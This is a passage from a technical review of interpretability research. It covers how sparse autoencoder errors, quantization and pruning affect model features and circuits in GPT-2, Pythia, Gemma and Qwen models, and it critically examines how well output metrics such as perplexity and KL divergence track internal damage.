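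Random directions were an unfair baseline because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Heimersheim and Mendel had tried to correct for this by moving each activation towards another one. But Lee and Heimersheim (2024) pointed out in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* that this also subtracts the original activation, which itself has a strong effect. They instead used the difference between two unrelated activations, either real ones or random ones with the same pattern of variation. Compared with these baselines, the divergence caused by SAE errors was no longer unusually large. At layer 6 it nearly equalled the baseline divergence for SAEs of varying sparsity, though elsewhere the match depended considerably on the layer. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) describes the effect as having disappeared,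 which slightly overstates these results.

The better baselines resolve most of the puzzle about SAEs, but the direction of a change still affects how much the output responds. GPT-2 responds more to a typical difference between activations than to a random vector of the same length. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, likewise found it more sensitive to changes towards real activations than to changes in random directions. SAEs trained on the output provide the clearest case of a large internal change that the output barely reflects. Lee and Heimersheim extended each SAE's error to increasing lengths. For standard SAEs, the divergence rose much as it did for the improved baseline, but for output-trained SAEs it stayed low until the error reached a length of about 50 and then rose sharply. Two unrelated activations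 in that layer are about 82 apart on average, so an error more than half that long had little effect on the predictions.

There is less evidence from larger models. Engels and colleagues studied SAEs for models with up to 9 billion parameters and split each error into a part that a linear function of the activation could predict and a remainder. When they put the parts back into Gemma 2 9B separately, each raised the loss roughly in proportion to its size. This suggests that the length of an SAE error is a fair guide to its effect within that model, but does not show how a random error of equal length would compare. A reader of Gurnee's post tested another small model, Pythia-70M, alongside GPT-2 small. In the first attention layer of GPT-2, the random errors had a very large effect, which the reader attributed to using bigger errors than Gurnee had. Any comparison between model sizes would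 therefore have to match the relative length of the errors as well as the layer and the baseline.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, come closer to a comparison across sizes, although they changed the input text rather than the activations. They used gradients to pick harmful replacements for some of the tokens, then put random tokens in the same positions as a control. The chosen tokens disrupted the output more than the random ones in all six models tested (the four sizes of GPT-2 and two Qwen2.5 models), none of which had more than about 1.5 billion parameters. The chosen tokens also disrupted the internal representations more in GPT-2 small. Chan and colleagues ran the full internal comparison only on that model, so the results don't show whether the larger models' representations changed by as much for the same change in output.

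## Feature and circuit damage under quantization and pruning

Rounding a model's weights (quantization) or deleting some of them (pruning) changes both its outputs and its internals. Researchers can measure both changes on the same altered model, so compression is the most direct way to draw a damage curve. The closest attempts so far date from 2026 and cover models with at most 9 billion parameters. Most report perplexity, though KL divergence would have been better.

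### Feature survival in rounded models

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, tested Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, which has about 30 times as many parameters. Duan quantized the weights to between 8 and 4 bits by dividing each group's range into equal steps and rounding each weight to the nearest step. If the largest weight in a group is 1, a weight of 0.100 becomes 0.102 at 8 bits and 0.143 at 4 bits.

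Duan then ran the original and the rounded model on identical text and passed the activations from one layer of each through the same frozen SAE. Each feature's score is the correlation between its activations before rounding, $a$, and after, $a'$, across all tokens:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a, a')}{\sigma_{a}\,\sigma_{a'}}$$

Here cov is the covariance and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Duan calls a feature degraded if its score is between 0.5 and the survival cutoff of 0.9, and damaged if its score is below 0.5. Only features active on more than one token in a thousand are counted. Because only the model's weights change, differences between separately trained SAEs can't affect the scores within one model. A feature whose activations all halved would still score 1, so the measure misses pure changes of scale.

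The table gives the results, with delta loss calculated from the change in perplexity.

| Bits | Pythia-70M: perplexity (delta loss, nats) | Pythia-70M: features surviving | Gemma-2-2B: perplexity (delta loss, nats) | Gemma-2-2B: features surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% (0.010) | 98.3% | +2.6% (0.026) | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% (0.022) | 86.3% | −5.6% (−0.058) | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% (0.137) | 62.4% | +4.0% (0.039) | 51.3% |
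| 5 | +71.2% (0.538) | 38.0% | +17.7% (0.163) | 27.7% |
| 4 | +371% (1.550) | 14.5% | +46.1% (0.379) | 12.4% |

Perplexity tracks feature damage in Pythia, where perplexity rises and feature survival falls at every step, but not in Gemma. Rounding Gemma to 7 bits improved perplexity by 5.6% while 18.7% of the active features degraded. The improvement appeared in each of five random samples of the text. When Duan measured perplexity with longer contexts, the 6-bit version also beat the original, although only half of its features survived.

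These results are evidence against perplexity and delta loss more than against output metrics in general. Duan also measured the mean squared change in Gemma's token scores, which was 0.18 at 8 bits, 0.62 at 7 bits and 1.76 at 6 bits. The output therefore moved further from the original model's even where the loss fell. If the likely tokens' scores changed about as much as the average token's, the KL divergence at 7 bits could be up to 0.3 nats by the variance formula for small changes. Duan didn't measure KL divergence, but it would probably have ranked these three versions correctly.

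Features counted as "not surviving" can also be only partly degraded. At 6 bits, 48.7% of Gemma's features scored between 0.5 and 0.9, and none scored lower. The survival rate also depends on the cutoff. Pythia's rate at 6 bits would be 80% with a cutoff of 0.8 instead of 0.9, and 44% with a cutoff of 0.95.

### Pythia and Gemma at equal loss

Duan doesn't compare the two models at the same delta loss, but the table contains enough to calculate it. Pythia at 6 bits has a delta loss of 0.137 nats and keeps 62% of its features. Gemma passes through 0.137 nats somewhere between 6 and 5 bits, and a straight line between those two points gives

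$$51.3 - \frac{0.137-0.039}{0.163-0.039}\times(51.3-27.7) \approx 33$$

At equal delta loss, Gemma would keep about 33% of its features and Pythia 62%. The same calculation on the average correlation also puts Gemma lower, at 0.79 compared with 0.89 for Pythia, so the choice of cutoff doesn't explain the gap.

Most of the gap comes from how much rounding affects each model's outputs. At any given number of bits, the two models keep fairly similar shares of their features, but at 5 bits Pythia's loss rises by 0.54 nats and Gemma's by only 0.16. This is consistent with larger models' loss tending to rise less under rounding. The same limit on the increase in loss therefore allows coarser rounding in Gemma, which degrades more of its features.

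This result would refute comparability for this kind of change if it held up, but the evidence is weak, mainly because of the choice of layer. Duan took Pythia's activations after the fifth of its six layers. After the third layer of the same 6-bit model, 99.95% of features survived, 38 percentage points more than after the fifth. This difference within one model, at the same delta loss, is larger than the 29-point gap between Pythia and Gemma. Duan took Gemma's activations after 13 of its 26 layers, so matching the relative depth would mean using Pythia's third layer, which would widen the gap to 99.95% against 33%. Pythia has only six layers, so the two models can't be matched on the number of layers through which errors have accumulated. Duan concludes that the results aren't specific to one layer, which is fair for the direction of the effect but not for its size.

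The two SAEs also differ. Features with higher peak activations were much more likely to survive 6-bit rounding. In the quarter of features with the lowest peaks, 13% survived in Pythia and 5% in Gemma, compared with 96% and 92% in the quarter with the highest peaks. An SAE with many low-peak features will therefore make its model look fragile.

Gemma's loss figures are doubtful as well. Duan split the text into blocks of 512 tokens for Pythia and 256 for Gemma. The unrounded Gemma had a perplexity of 458.5, against 67.8 for the far smaller Pythia. Longer contexts brought Gemma's perplexity down to 46.4, but Duan didn't repeat the 5-bit test with them, so the matched comparison can't be redone. At the smallest changes in loss, the order of the models reverses. Gemma at 8 bits keeps 99% of its features with a loss change of 0.026 nats, while Pythia at 7 bits keeps 86% with a change of 0.022.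 However, a difference this small means little in a model whose loss can fall when its weights are rounded.

The direction of the main result agrees with the case for lost training compute, which predicts more damage per nat in the stronger model. But the data can't test the conversion, because Gemma had the higher loss in this evaluation. The formula would therefore treat Gemma as the weaker model and predict the opposite.

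With only two models, any difference could also come from something other than size. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) compared the distances between a model's representations of different emotions before and after 8-bit quantization. The two sets of distances correlated at 0.527 in Llama 3.1 8B but only 0.215 in Mistral 7B, which is nearly the same size. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) counted the neurons that contribute substantially to a prediction. Quantization increased the count in Phi-2 and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and reduced it in two 7-billion-parameter models. That could be a trend with size, but the models weren't compared at equal output divergence.

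### Pruning and perturbation energy

To test whether pruning damages features differently from rounding, Duan deleted the smallest weights from each model until its perplexity roughly matched that of the 6-bit version. In Pythia, this meant deleting 17.5% of the weights, and 61.0% of features survived, almost the same as with rounding. In Gemma, only 38.6% of features survived pruning. The pruned Gemma had slightly higher perplexity than the 6-bit version, but at the same delta loss, interpolation between the rounding results still gives 47% survival. In both models, the two methods mostly damaged the same features, with a rank correlation of 0.98 between their damage scores.

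Deleting the smallest weights, known as magnitude pruning, is a crude way to choose. Gupte, Zhang and Khalili (2026), in *When Pruning Meets Interpretability*, explain why in terms of perturbation energy. If pruning changes a layer's weights by $\Delta W$, it changes the layer's output on an input $x$ by $\Delta W x$. The perturbation energy is the average squared length of that change:

$$\varepsilon^2 = \mathbb{E}\,\|\Delta W x\|^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big(\Delta W\,\Sigma\,\Delta W^{\top}\big), \qquad \Sigma = \mathbb{E}[xx^{\top}]$$

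The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how large the inputs typically are and how they vary together. Suppose one weight is 0.1 and its input has a mean square of 100, while another weight is 0.5 and its input has a mean square of 1. Deleting the first weight removes 0.1² × 100 = 1 unit of energy, and deleting the second removes 0.5² × 1 = 0.25. Magnitude pruning deletes the first because it is smaller, but Wanda accounts for input size as well and deletes the second. SparseGPT, a more elaborate method, also uses how the inputs vary together.

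Gupte and colleagues then bound the damage to a frozen SAE. If $E$ is its mean squared reconstruction error,

$$\sqrt{E_{\text{pruned}}} \;\le\; \sqrt{E_{\text{original}}} + (1+L)\,\varepsilon$$

where $L$ is the most that the SAE's output can move per unit of movement in its input. The bound says how bad things can get, so low energy guarantees safety but high energy doesn't prove damage.

Gupte and colleagues pruned half the weights of Gemma-2-2B and measured the energy. Magnitude pruning produced about twice as much energy as SparseGPT or Wanda and did the most harm to the SAEs, as the theory predicts. But the theory's finer predictions failed. SparseGPT had lower energy than Wanda in the early, middle and late layers, yet the SAEs explained more of the variance in the activations after Wanda. The middle layers (9 to 17 of 26) had the lowest energy of the three groups but the greatest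 damage, averaged over all the measures. Gupte and colleagues attribute this to errors that accumulate from earlier layers, which the energy omits because it is calculated one layer at a time. Duan's SAE for Gemma is at layer 12, within this fragile range, which is another reason to distrust the comparison with Pythia.

### Whether features keep their role

A feature can still activate on the right tokens but lose its original effect. Gupte and colleagues tested for this with two scores from SAEBench. For the bias-removal score, they trained a classifier on data in which gender and profession coincide, deleted the SAE's gender features, and measured how much less the classifier relied on gender. For the selectivity score, they deleted the features for one category and checked whether only that category's classifier got worse. The table shows both scores, averaged over layers, before and after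 magnitude pruning of half the weights. The KL score is calculated like the fraction of loss recovered, but with KL divergence in place of delta loss.

| Model | KL score | Bias removal | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.926 → 0.642 | 0.073 → 0.005 | 0.051 → 0.042 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.987 → 0.968 | 0.284 → 0.182 | 0.045 → 0.013 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.972 → 0.967 | 0.363 → 0.363 | 0.050 → 0.021 |
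| Gemma-2-9B | 0.991 → 0.983 | 0.324 → 0.231 | 0.060 → 0.030 |

In the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B, the KL score fell only from 0.989 to 0.964, while bias removal fell by 57% and selectivity by 79%. Gupte and colleagues conclude that the KL score understates the damage. This is partly because the score uses a zero baseline, as the fraction of loss recovered does. KL divergence did register the damage, since the score's shortfall from 1 more than tripled.

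Within the Gemma family, the larger model lost less at equal sparsity. Bias removal fell by 29% in the 9-billion-parameter model and 36% in the smaller one, while selectivity fell by 51% and 71%, respectively. These figures can't be used to plot damage against output divergence, because the KL score compares the pruned model with and without its SAE, not with the original model. If pruning also changed the larger model's output less, its damage at equal divergence could match or exceed the smaller model's.

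In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) trained new SAEs on pruned versions of three models with 1 to 2 billion parameters and looked for matching directions in the old and new dictionaries. To test whether features that survived pruning mattered more to the model, they deleted each of the 100 best-matched and 100 worst-matched features and measured the KL divergence at the last token of 64 prompts. The KL divergence differed by at most 1.2% between the two groups.

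Borobia and colleagues infer that a feature's survival doesn't predict its causal importance, but their test may not have been able to detect a difference. Deleting one feature among thousands apparently moved the output by 0.27 to 0.91 nats, which is implausibly large. They describe comparing the result with the original output, so each figure probably includes the SAE's entire error, which is the same whichever feature they delete. In Gemma 3 1B, the SAE used 64 of its 9,216 features at a time, so the average feature was active on only 0.7% of tokens, and deleting it would often have changed almost nothing. Even a cleaner test would measure only the size of a feature's effect, and a feature could move the output as much as before but towards different tokens.

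Perplexity and feature survival also disagree in some of Borobia and colleagues' results, which they don't discuss. With 20% of the weights removed from Gemma 3 1B, Wanda gave a higher perplexity than magnitude pruning (286 versus 94), but more features survived (84% versus 73%). The same reversal appears at 30%. They write that Wanda had the lower perplexity in every model, which contradicts these figures, so either that statement or the figures are wrong.

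Rare features survived better than common ones. In Gemma 3 1B with 30% of the weights removed by magnitude, 76% of the rarest fifth of features survived, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Some of this difference may be an artefact, because rarely active features get little training. If two SAEs start from the same random directions, their rare features could match simply because they have barely moved. SAEs trained from different random starts on the same model shared fewer than 4% of their features. But Duan's frozen SAE avoids this problem and also showed more damage to common features.

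The strongest theoretical support for the compute equivalent assumes that a change to the model destroys the rarest skills first. If pruning and quantization mainly damage what the model uses often, a given rise in loss would correspond to fewer lost skills than that assumption implies. However, features aren't skills, and a rare skill may rely on common features.

### An inverted circuit in GPT-2

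The clearest evidence on circuits comes from GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit. In *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026) removed 30%, 50% or 70% of either the attention heads or the MLP neurons, choosing them by magnitude or at random. They measured perplexity on simple children's stories and tested the model on 300 sentences that should be completed with one of two names. They also calculated how much the circuit's "name mover" heads, which copy a name into the output, contributed to the correct answer. The table shows results for the original model and the four versions with 30% removed. Its last column gives accuracy on a second task, completing a span of years with a later year.

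| Removed | Perplexity | CKA with original | Name accuracy | Name movers' contribution, relative to original | Year accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5 | 1 | 94.8% | 100% | 94.0% |
| Heads, by magnitude | 23.4 | 0.941 | 51.4% | 9% | 66.1% |
| Neurons, by magnitude | 74.6 | 0.698 | 17.7% | −31% | 0.2% |
| Neurons, at random | 102.1 | 0.825 | 35.6% | −9% | 33.8% |
| Heads, at random | 140.1 | 0.801 | 36.4% | −9% | 49.9% |

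Removing neurons by magnitude inverted the circuit. All 26 of its heads were still in place, but the name movers now attended to the wrong person. Given "After Anna and Tom left, Tom wrote to", such a model tends to answer "Tom" instead of "Anna". One of the heads gave 65% of its attention to the repeated name and 5% to the correct one. Perplexity still ranks this model (74.6) above the one that lost heads at random (140.1), even though the second model's circuit was much less inverted. The same misranking occurs on the years task.

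Faumi and Sumanathilaka argue that accuracy obscures this kind of failure, but their own figures don't support them. Accuracy was 17.7%, the lowest of all twelve pruned models and well below the 50% expected from guessing between two names, which makes the fault obvious. The measure that missed it was an average over unrelated text, as with the rare skills discussed earlier. Testing the right behaviour on the output alone would have caught it. CKA also ranked the inverted model as the more damaged of the two. CKA did worse on a version with half the heads removed by magnitude, where it was still 0.917 even though the name movers contributed nothing.

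The cause of the inversion is uncertain. In their method section, Faumi and Sumanathilaka write that magnitude pruning removed the neurons with the smallest weights, but they explain the result by saying it removed the largest ones, which encode the names and positions the heads rely on. Either the explanation is wrong or the experiment didn't test ordinary magnitude pruning. Another possible cause is that they ranked neurons across the whole network when pruning by magnitude but took an equal share from each layer when pruning at random. Ranking across the network could remove almost all the neurons from some early layers. A frozen SAE's relative error at layer 1 rose from 0.44 to 156 in the inverted model, but only to 0.69 when neurons were pruned at random.

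Damage outside the circuit could produce the inversion either way, since the heads were untouched. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports a related experiment in which keeping 30 circuit heads of Qwen3-4B at 8 bits, while the rest of the model ran at lower precision, raised two probe scores by only about 0.02, from 0.43 and 0.15. Protecting a circuit's components may do little if the information reaching them is already corrupted.

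Perplexity's misranking in GPT-2 involves two different kinds of change, whereas a damage curve covers only one. But perplexity can also fail to track circuit damage along a single curve. When Faumi and Sumanathilaka removed 30%, 50% and 70% of the neurons by magnitude, perplexity rose from 75 to 262 to 18,934. Name accuracy also rose, from 18% to 34% to 42%, and the correct name's average lead in score over the wrong name went from −2.5 to −1.3 to −0.7, compared with +2.9 in the original model. As perplexity grows, the damage shrinks if it is measured by distance from the original lead, but increases if it is measured by how much of the circuit still has any effect, because the inverted signal is fading into noise. Whether perplexity tracks the damage therefore depends on whether a circuit that favors the wrong name counts as more or less damaged than one that no longer has any effect.

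The inverted model's loss had risen by 1.9 nats and the other model's by 2.5, far more than anyone would accept as a tolerance for output divergence. Faumi and Sumanathilaka used one random seed, did no retraining after pruning, and tested no model larger than GPT-2 small. Their results show that perplexity can misrank badly broken models, but not what happens to a circuit at 0.02 nats.

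## Sparse autoencoders and replacement models across model sizes

The compression experiments used SAEs to measure damage to the model. Researchers also splice SAEs into unaltered models to judge the SAEs themselves, and they often take a low delta loss as a sign that an SAE has found the features the model uses. For this inference to hold in GPT-4 as well as in GPT-2, SAEs with better output scores must recover more of the model's features, and that relation must stay the same as the model grows.

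### Larger models need larger dictionaries

Gao and colleagues trained SAEs with 32 active features per token on a series of models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup but differ in size. Larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error. The scaling exponent was also worse in larger models, so each doubling of the dictionary reduced the error by a smaller fraction.

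Their fitted formula for GPT-4 gives a sense of the cost. With 32 active features it reduces to

$$E \approx 0.20 + 1.49\,n^{-0.163}$$

where $n$ is the number of features and $E$ is the reconstruction error as a share of the activations' variance. The error falls from 0.36 with 1 million features to 0.30 with 16 million, and no dictionary of any size would bring it below 0.20. Halving the part above this floor takes about 70 times as many features. In a smaller model with an exponent of 0.2 (an illustrative value), it would take 32 times as many. Larger dictionaries also need more training text, and the amount grew slightly faster for GPT-4 (as $n^{0.65}$) than for GPT-2 small (as $n^{0.6}$). If the cost per token is proportional to $n$, 70 times as many features require more than 1,000 times the compute.

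A researcher comparing GPT-2 with GPT-4 therefore can't match both dictionary size and reconstruction error. With the same dictionary size, reconstruction is worse in GPT-4. Matching the error requires a much larger dictionary for GPT-4, and dictionary size affects which features an SAE learns.

### When a lower loss comes with better features

Gao and colleagues compared delta loss with three measures of feature quality: the single-feature probes described earlier, explainability, and the sparsity of effects. For explainability, they turned each feature's activating text into simple patterns of words and wildcards, then checked how well the patterns predicted the feature's activity on new text. For the sparsity of effects, they deleted one feature at a time and estimated what share of the output scores changed. The table shows which models they report for each measure and how that measure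 generally responded to two changes that lower the loss.

| Measure | Models | Larger dictionary | More active features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delta loss | GPT-2 small and GPT-4 | Better | Better |
| Probes | GPT-2 small, and some GPT-4 SAEs | Better | Better, then worse |
| Explainability | GPT-2 small | Better | Worse |
| Sparsity of effects | GPT-2 small | Better | Better, then worse |

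In GPT-2 small, features usually improve when a larger dictionary lowers the loss, but they may not when the loss falls because more features are active. There is much less evidence from GPT-4. Probe scores improved during training and beat a baseline of raw residual stream dimensions, but that doesn't show whether the GPT-4 SAEs with the lowest loss had the best features. Gao and colleagues also remark that many feature activations, especially in GPT-4, don't yet fit a single clear meaning. This hints at worse features in the larger model, though they give no figure for it.

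Karvonen and colleagues found that even larger dictionaries don't improve every measure. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, with about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 features each, and scored them on eight measures. In Gemma, larger dictionaries recovered more of the loss and had features that were easier to explain, but for most designs they did worse on bias removal and absorption. In absorption, a feature for words starting with S might activate on 95% of such words but fail on an arbitrary 5%, because features for those particular words activate instead. Reconstruction doesn't get worse, since the specific feature also supplies what the general one would have, and the SAE uses one fewer active feature. All the SAEs were trained on the same amount of text, so some of the decline could come from undertrained features in the larger dictionaries.

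Loss also did not reliably show which design was best. The Matryoshka design had an advantage at separating concepts even though it ranked fifth of the seven designs on loss with fewer than 100 active features. At the usual sparsity levels, it was the best on five of the eight measures and led by about 30% to 40% on absorption and bias removal. Gated SAEs had a better loss than the p-annealing design but did worse on absorption.

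This disagreement between loss and feature quality depended on the model. In Pythia-160M, the designs compared much as before on reconstruction, but Matryoshka lost its advantage in bias removal. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that a model this small represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the test to work. Checking only Pythia could therefore have missed that loss was a poor guide to bias removal in Gemma. Two models from different families can't establish a trend with size, but they do show that a check on a small model may not hold for a larger one.

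Increasing the number of active features can make features less reliable while improving the reconstruction. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) trained SAEs on GPT-2 and tested whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase of it. Raising the number of active features from 32 to 128 cut reconstruction error by a third in the largest dictionary, but the share of paraphrases on which rare features stayed active fell from 65% to 50%. Dictionary size made almost no difference. When 128 features can be active, rare features tend to make the cutoff by narrow margins, so a small change in the activation can turn them off. Part of the drop may reflect the definition of "rare", which covers features active roughly 0.5% to 5% of the time. When more features are active on every token, some that were previously below that range can enter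 it.

### Controls with known features, random weights and new seeds

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAEs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each activation was a sum of about 20 features, and some features appeared far more often than others. Four SAE designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK design recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7% to 9%. SAEs with equal reconstruction can therefore differ about fivefold in the share of true features they recover.

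Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common ones. This supports the idea that SAEs miss rare features first, which the case for compute equivalents relies on. It also suggests that reconstruction scores are less informative about models with many rare features, and larger models probably have more of them. Suppose an SAE recovers 250 of 3,200 features (8%) and explains 71% of the variance. If the model had another 3,200 features so rare that they made up only 1% of the variance, the share recovered would drop to 4%, while the explained variance would only drop to 70%.

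Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with three partly random versions on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. One version froze the feature directions at random values, another did the same with the encoder, and the third let the directions move only while their cosine similarity to a random starting point stayed at 0.8 or more. The partly random SAEs scored about as well as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts in the model (0.73 against 0.72).

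The version with movable directions can end up far from random. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a true feature at right angles to that point, whereas two random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Explained variance of 0.79 rather than 0.85 also means 40% more error, because 21% of the variance is unexplained instead of 15%. An output metric might therefore distinguish these SAEs better than the interpretability and probing scores do.

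Another control trains the SAE as usual but on a language model with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge which tokens activated the feature. At 6.9 billion parameters, features from the random models scored about as well as those from the trained model. The gap was wider at 70 million. A high interpretability score is therefore weaker evidence of learned computation in a larger model than in a smaller one.

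In the trained models, however, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, while in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues point out that the SAEs may be describing the random models correctly, since even an untrained network passes on some of the structure of its input. Their control can't test delta loss, because a random model predicts text badly with or without an SAE.

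Retraining an SAE on the same model and data with a different random seed changes its features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) found that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one MLP of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. TopK SAEs varied more between seeds than an older design, even at equal sparsity, although Gao and colleagues had found that TopK gave better loss.

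*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how such different dictionaries can score alike. Features that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. The others individually contribute little and mostly respond to rare surface patterns in the text. As a group, these other features occupy similar regions of activation space across seeds, so the dictionaries may differ mainly in how they divide up those regions. A good output score is therefore some evidence for the recurring features and very little for the rest. Anyone plotting a damage curve could count only the recurring features, so that feature survival depends less on the seed.

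### Adapting the model to a fixed dictionary

Delta loss also depends on the layers after the SAE. Chen, Engels and Tegmark showed this in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* by freezing the SAE and training the language model around it. They added a correction $AB$, the product of two much smaller matrices, to each weight matrix $W$ and trained only these corrections to bring the spliced model's predictions closer to the original's. After 15 million tokens of training, the corrections removed 30% to 55% of the delta loss in models from Google's Gemma 2 family.

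In these tests, only the layers after the SAE changed. The SAE received the same activations as before, so it produced the same features and reconstruction on every token. Its probe, absorption and reconstruction scores could not have changed, yet the delta loss fell by up to half. Delta loss measures how well an SAE and the later layers work together, so it can improve even when the features stay the same.

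The result also suggests that delta loss overstates how much information an SAE loses. The later layers receive only the reconstruction, so any information they learned to use must already have been there, in a form the original weights handled badly. Correcting only the next layer produced 88% of the improvement. The corrections may also have improved the models in general, since the corrected models did slightly better on one benchmark even without the SAE. The compute equivalent has the same weakness as delta loss. If corrections halved the delta loss behind GPT-4's figure of 10%, the figure would rise to 29% on the illustrative curve, even though the dictionary would be the same.

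Chen and colleagues found no sign of the altered computational paths that had worried Braun and colleagues, since activations in the later layers moved slightly closer to the original model's. In a separate test on Gemma-2-2B, they also corrected the layers before the SAE, which changed its input. The same dictionary then scored higher on probes (0.760, up from 0.732) and bias removal (0.314, up from 0.289), while interpretability and absorption barely changed. The quality of a dictionary's features, as these tests measure it, therefore also depends on the model.

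The corrections removed a larger share of the delta loss in larger models. Chen and colleagues think this may be because the larger models had more delta loss to begin with. The next table shows accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions, and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a passage.

| Model | MMLU: original | With SAE | With SAE and corrections | HellaSwag: original | With SAE | With SAE and corrections |
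|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 55.0 | 50.9 | 52.1 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0 | 64.2 | 65.7 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 59.6 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 72.1 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 62.7 |

Of the three models, the largest lost the fewest points on MMLU but the most on HellaSwag when an SAE was spliced in, so there is no clear trend with size. The SAEs may also have had different dictionary sizes. Chen and colleagues describe comparing SAEs with 16,000 features in all three models, but *Gemma Scope* (2024), which presents these SAEs, describes dictionaries of 131,000 features for the 27-billion-parameter model. If Chen and colleagues used one of those, the largest model had an advantage.

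### Replacement models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters

Errors compound when substitutes are inserted at many layers. Chen and colleagues measured a loss of 2.60 nats in Llama-3.1-8B with one SAE inserted, 3.55 with three and 9.88 with five. The five-SAE loss is worse than guessing from word frequencies alone. Training the model with the SAEs in place reduced these losses to 2.25, 2.45 and 2.94. Replacing every layer therefore gives errors more chances to build up in a deeper model.

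Some replacement models therefore leave the residual stream alone and swap out only the MLPs. A transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts its output as a sum of a few features. *Gemma Scope* reports that transcoders raised the loss of a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than SAEs on the same MLPs' outputs did. This is unsurprising, because an SAE only has to compress the output it is given, while a transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input.

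In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used transcoders to study how four Qwen3 models extract facts from a conversation, update a store of facts and answer questions from it. They compared each replacement model's predictions with the original model's on 50 prompts per task. Every transcoder had 163,840 features, so the smaller models had many more features per dimension.

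| Model | Features per dimension | Transcoder version | Same top token | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 160 | Fewer active features | 98.7% | 0.0004 |
| Qwen3-4B | 64 | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40 | Standard | 97.3% | 0.0015 |
| Qwen3-14B | 32 | Fewer active features | 98.7% | 0.0012 |

In the 4-billion-parameter model, deleting the ten main features for extracting facts changed the probability of the model's chosen token by 0.697 more than deleting random features did. In the smallest model, the difference was 0.004. Mao and colleagues argue that poor transcoders can't explain this small difference, because the smallest replacement model had 98.7% agreement, and that the circuit itself must therefore be missing or too weak to detect.

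The fidelity figures don't support such a strong conclusion. With 150 prompts per model, the difference between 98.7% and 97.3% is two prompts. The KL divergences are also surprisingly small. In the splice-in comparison described earlier, a single SAE raised GPT-2's loss by 0.081 nats, which is 30 to 200 times as large as these divergences, even though the transcoders here replace every MLP in the network. One possible reason is that Mao and colleagues measured KL at a single token after a fixed opening, where the model may put so much probability on one token that small changes in the scores barely affect KL.

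Error terms are another possible reason. When Mao and colleagues trace circuits, they add to each transcoder's output whatever it got wrong on that prompt. A replacement model with these terms should match the original almost exactly, however poor its transcoders are. They don't say whether the fidelity test included the terms. If it did, the test couldn't measure the quality of the transcoders. Including the terms would also explain why the versions with fewer active features did as well as the standard ones or better, even though using fewer features normally makes reconstruction worse.

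Even when a transcoder's output genuinely matches the MLP's, it can produce that output by the wrong mechanism. Suppose an MLP raises a token's score by 1 for French text and, separately, by 1 for legal text, and that all the French text in the training data is legal. A transcoder could learn one feature for French legal text that adds 2 and another for other legal text that adds 1. Training for sparsity favours this solution because it matches the MLP on all the training data with one active feature at a time, where a faithful copy would sometimes need two. A circuit diagram based on this transcoder would show a mechanism that the model doesn't have, and the error would appear in the output only on French text that wasn't legal. Larger dictionaries have more room for such combined features, and Karvonen and colleagues found that absorption, a closely related problem, usually gets worse as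 dictionaries grow. The smallest Qwen3 model had five times as many features per dimension as the largest.

A computation spread over many features would also be harder to detect by deleting ten of them. When Mao and colleagues deleted 100 features instead, the effect grew from 0.224 to 0.358 in the 8-billion-parameter model but barely changed in the 4-billion-parameter model. They report no such test for the smallest model, whose features for this task were scattered over ten layers. That model still recalled 54% of the facts correctly in the full system, so some part of it must do the extraction. Attention heads, which transcoders don't cover, could be responsible.

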